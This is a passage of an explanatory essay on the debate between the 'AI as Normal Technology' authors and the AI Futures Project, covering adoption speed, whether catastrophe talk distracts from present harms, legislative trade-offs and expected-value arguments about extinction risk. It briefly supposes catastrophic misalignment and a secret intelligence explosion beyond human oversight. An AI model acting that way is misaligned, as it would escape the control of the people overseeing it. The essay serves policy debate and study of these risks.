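*AI 2027*, published the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the essay by the same AI Futures Project writers, argues that the boldest users, not the most cautious, determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool while its doctors ask a chatbot for advice. In one study, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

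These figures count anyone who uses AI at all, so they don't contradict the low share of working hours. The reply's better point is that an intelligence explosion would require rapid adoption mainly inside AI companies, which have few regulations to slow them down and are very good at using AI. Records from 2026 support this, since Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code.

The two sides also disagree about how far machines could surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't do much better than trained teams at forecasting events such as elections, because luck plays a large part. The AI Futures Project accepts that luck sets a limit but sees no reason to think the limit is the current human record. Someone guessing in 1980 might have set the limit at the level of professional pundits, before Tetlock found people who forecast better.

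Authors from both sides later wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025. They agreed that AI able to do virtually everything the best humans can do would not be normal if it arrived within a decade. They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that current AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

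They both predicted that AI still wouldn't be able to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, that prediction has already failed, because an Anthropic model found its algorithm for 3-SAT in October 2026 with no human input. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a theorem changes little until people find a use for it. This is a fair answer about the economy, but not about AI research, where the same companies make the discoveries and use them.

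In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the economy but not of the risks. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, argued that AI's unpredictable dangers could justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from releasing products. In their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse. Their case on misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from new tools. For example, programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years, and defenders have used them to make software safer.

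They also argue that restrictions gain only a few months, because open models are so close behind the best ones. But even a few months could be valuable if AI improves rapidly. They explain more persuasively why governments neglect resilience. The executive branch can restrict a few AI companies by itself, whereas protecting every school, hospital and power grid requires new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies.

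By November, Narayanan and Kapoor had started a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call for evidence on the prospects of recursive self-improvement and on how quickly society adopts AI. They still expect human institutions to set the pace. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, so even on their view it makes sense to investigate whether that could happen.

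### Two different complaints

People who call superintelligence a distraction may mean that present harms are worse, or that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from them. The second claim is about cause and effect, so it could be false even if the first, a judgement about how bad and how likely various harms are, is true. For example, if fear of extinction led legislators to take an interest in AI for the first time and then pass a strong privacy law, talk of extinction would have helped with present harms.

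A common worry is that concern about superintelligence crowds out attention to other harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* compared talk of an all-powerful AI to a magician's sleight of hand. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a UK House of Lords committee said that apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though it didn't rule out a catastrophe. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) calls technology executives' apocalyptic talk a misdirection.

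Barrett's opening example doesn't fit well with the claim that concern about superintelligence distracts people from other harms. At a meeting with their congresswoman in New Jersey, Barrett's neighbours asked about self-improving machines taking over the world, and also about the resources that data centres use. One meeting proves very little, but experiments with more people have found something similar.

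### What happens when people read about catastrophe?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments. They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines with short introductions, or to read nothing. The headlines were about catastrophic risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. Participants then rated AI's capabilities and the likelihood and impact of various outcomes.

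The table shows how reading about catastrophe changed people's ratings of the immediate harms, compared with reading nothing.

| Experiment in 2024 | Participants | AI's capability to cause the harms (1–5) | Likelihood (1–10) | Impact (1–10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | 3,000 in the US | +0.18 | – | – |
| May | 3,000 in the US and UK | – | +0.36 | −0.42 |
| June | 4,800 in the US | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

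If talk of catastrophe distracted people, these numbers should be negative, but only one is. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, so they would expect three or four false positives at the usual 5% threshold even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, only the increase in February was still clearly significant, and the fall in May just missed the threshold.

That fall is still the best evidence for distraction in the paper, though the larger June experiment didn't reproduce it. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true effect in June was between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. The difference between the two months is more than chance would easily explain. It might be related to the British participants, or to the questions, since people rated one statement of each kind in May and all of them in June.

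In the June experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. But they rated the two about equal in impact. Human extinction would be worse than biased software, so a ten-point scale may not be a good measure of how bad people think an outcome would be.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) also found that talk of extinction has a limited effect on the public. They argue that it hasn't produced lasting political engagement and that people become more concerned when they hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. They wrote this before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed how people respond.

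*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes from Hoes and Gilardi's work that the distraction claim "simply is not true". But their experiments support the more careful claim Hoes makes in a statement from the University of Zurich, that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

### Lobbying, funding and legislation

The experiments can't show whether companies use talk of catastrophe to avoid rules on data, or whether funders and legislators neglect present harms because of it. Someone filling in a survey can rate every risk ten out of ten, but funders and legislators have limited money and time. A parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on rogue AI can't spend it on data brokers. Reading five headlines once is also very different from years of meetings with lobbyists.

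Counts of papers, staff and bills give a little more information. The AI Futures Project reported in 2025 that papers on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumbered papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. It counted over 400 people working on responsible AI at Microsoft, and estimated that all companies together had about 125 researchers working on catastrophic risks. It also found that most AI bills in US states dealt with present harms, and that no bill on catastrophic misalignment had become law.

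Work on catastrophic risk clearly didn't dominate the field by then. But these totals don't show how much work on present harms there would have been without concern about catastrophe. If that concern leads a committee to spend 40 hours on AI instead of five, present harms gain even if 30 of those hours go to catastrophe, because they get the other ten. The legislative count is also out of date, since California has passed SB 53 and Congress is considering several bills on catastrophic risk.

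The draft federal bill of June 2026 is a better example of what crowding out would look like, because it would have given up California's rule on training data in exchange for audits of the largest developers. The three main proposals now in Congress don't make that trade, which shows that legislators don't have to give up one concern to address the other.

### How much attention does a small risk deserve?

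The philosopher Huw Price thinks *Nature* made a basic mistake about risk. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

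Price's principle rests on simple arithmetic. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. A policy that reduced this chance by a tenth would save 80,000 lives on average, so it would be better than a policy certain to save 10,000. Someone could therefore be almost sure that superintelligence will never kill anyone and still want governments to work on reducing the risk.

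Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody knows what probability to use in this calculation. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, but there are no earlier cases of superintelligence and no reliable models of it. If the chance is only 1 in 10 billion, the same policy saves less than a tenth of a life on average. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that seemed in early 2025 to have about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements ruled it out.

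But the asteroid is a good example of why people should take speculative risks seriously even when they don't know how large the risks are, since astronomers responded to the uncertainty by continuing to measure. The AI Futures Project adds that skilled forecasters' estimates of the risk of dying in a nuclear war have differed tenfold, and that nobody has a precise model of how AI erodes social trust, though Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to address that erosion. It also notes that in early March 2020 many people dismissed a global pandemic as too speculative.

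Choosing a policy is harder when it might make things worse. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI to a few companies could increase the risk of catastrophe, because everyone would depend on the same few systems and safeguards. If a restriction is as likely to raise the risk by a tenth as to lower it by a tenth, its expected benefit is zero, however many lives are at stake. High stakes are then a good reason to study the problem, but a government can't use them to decide which policy to choose.

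Thorstad does not accept that high stakes justify high priority, because he thinks defenders of an intelligence explosion still need to provide unusually strong evidence for it. Price puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss the risk, because wrongly ignoring a catastrophe would do much more harm than wrongly preparing for one. Applied without limit, Price's rule would let anyone demand resources by describing a terrible enough disaster, however unlikely. Price replies that leading AI scientists put the risk far above such tiny probabilities. That answers the objection only for people who trust those scientists' estimates, and Thorstad thinks the arguments behind such estimates are too weak.

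Some people make the stakes much larger by counting all the future generations who would never live. Thorstad has argued in other work that this doesn't fit well with a high risk of extinction. If humanity has a 20% chance of dying out in every century, it can expect to survive about four more. Removing all the risk from the present century adds only one century to this, because the later dangers remain. The same is true if the risk is 1% per century. The benefit is astronomical only if the risk soon falls to a very low level and stays there. But this argument doesn't affect the calculation about the eight billion people alive today.

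The choice between present and future harms is often less stark than these arguments suggest. Both sides in the *Common Ground* essay support independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. An official who can inspect an AI company's records could look for misuse of personal data as well as signs of a secret intelligence explosion. Open models are harder to agree on because releasing them makes people less dependent on the companies that hold the most data, but nobody can recall a model that later proves dangerous.
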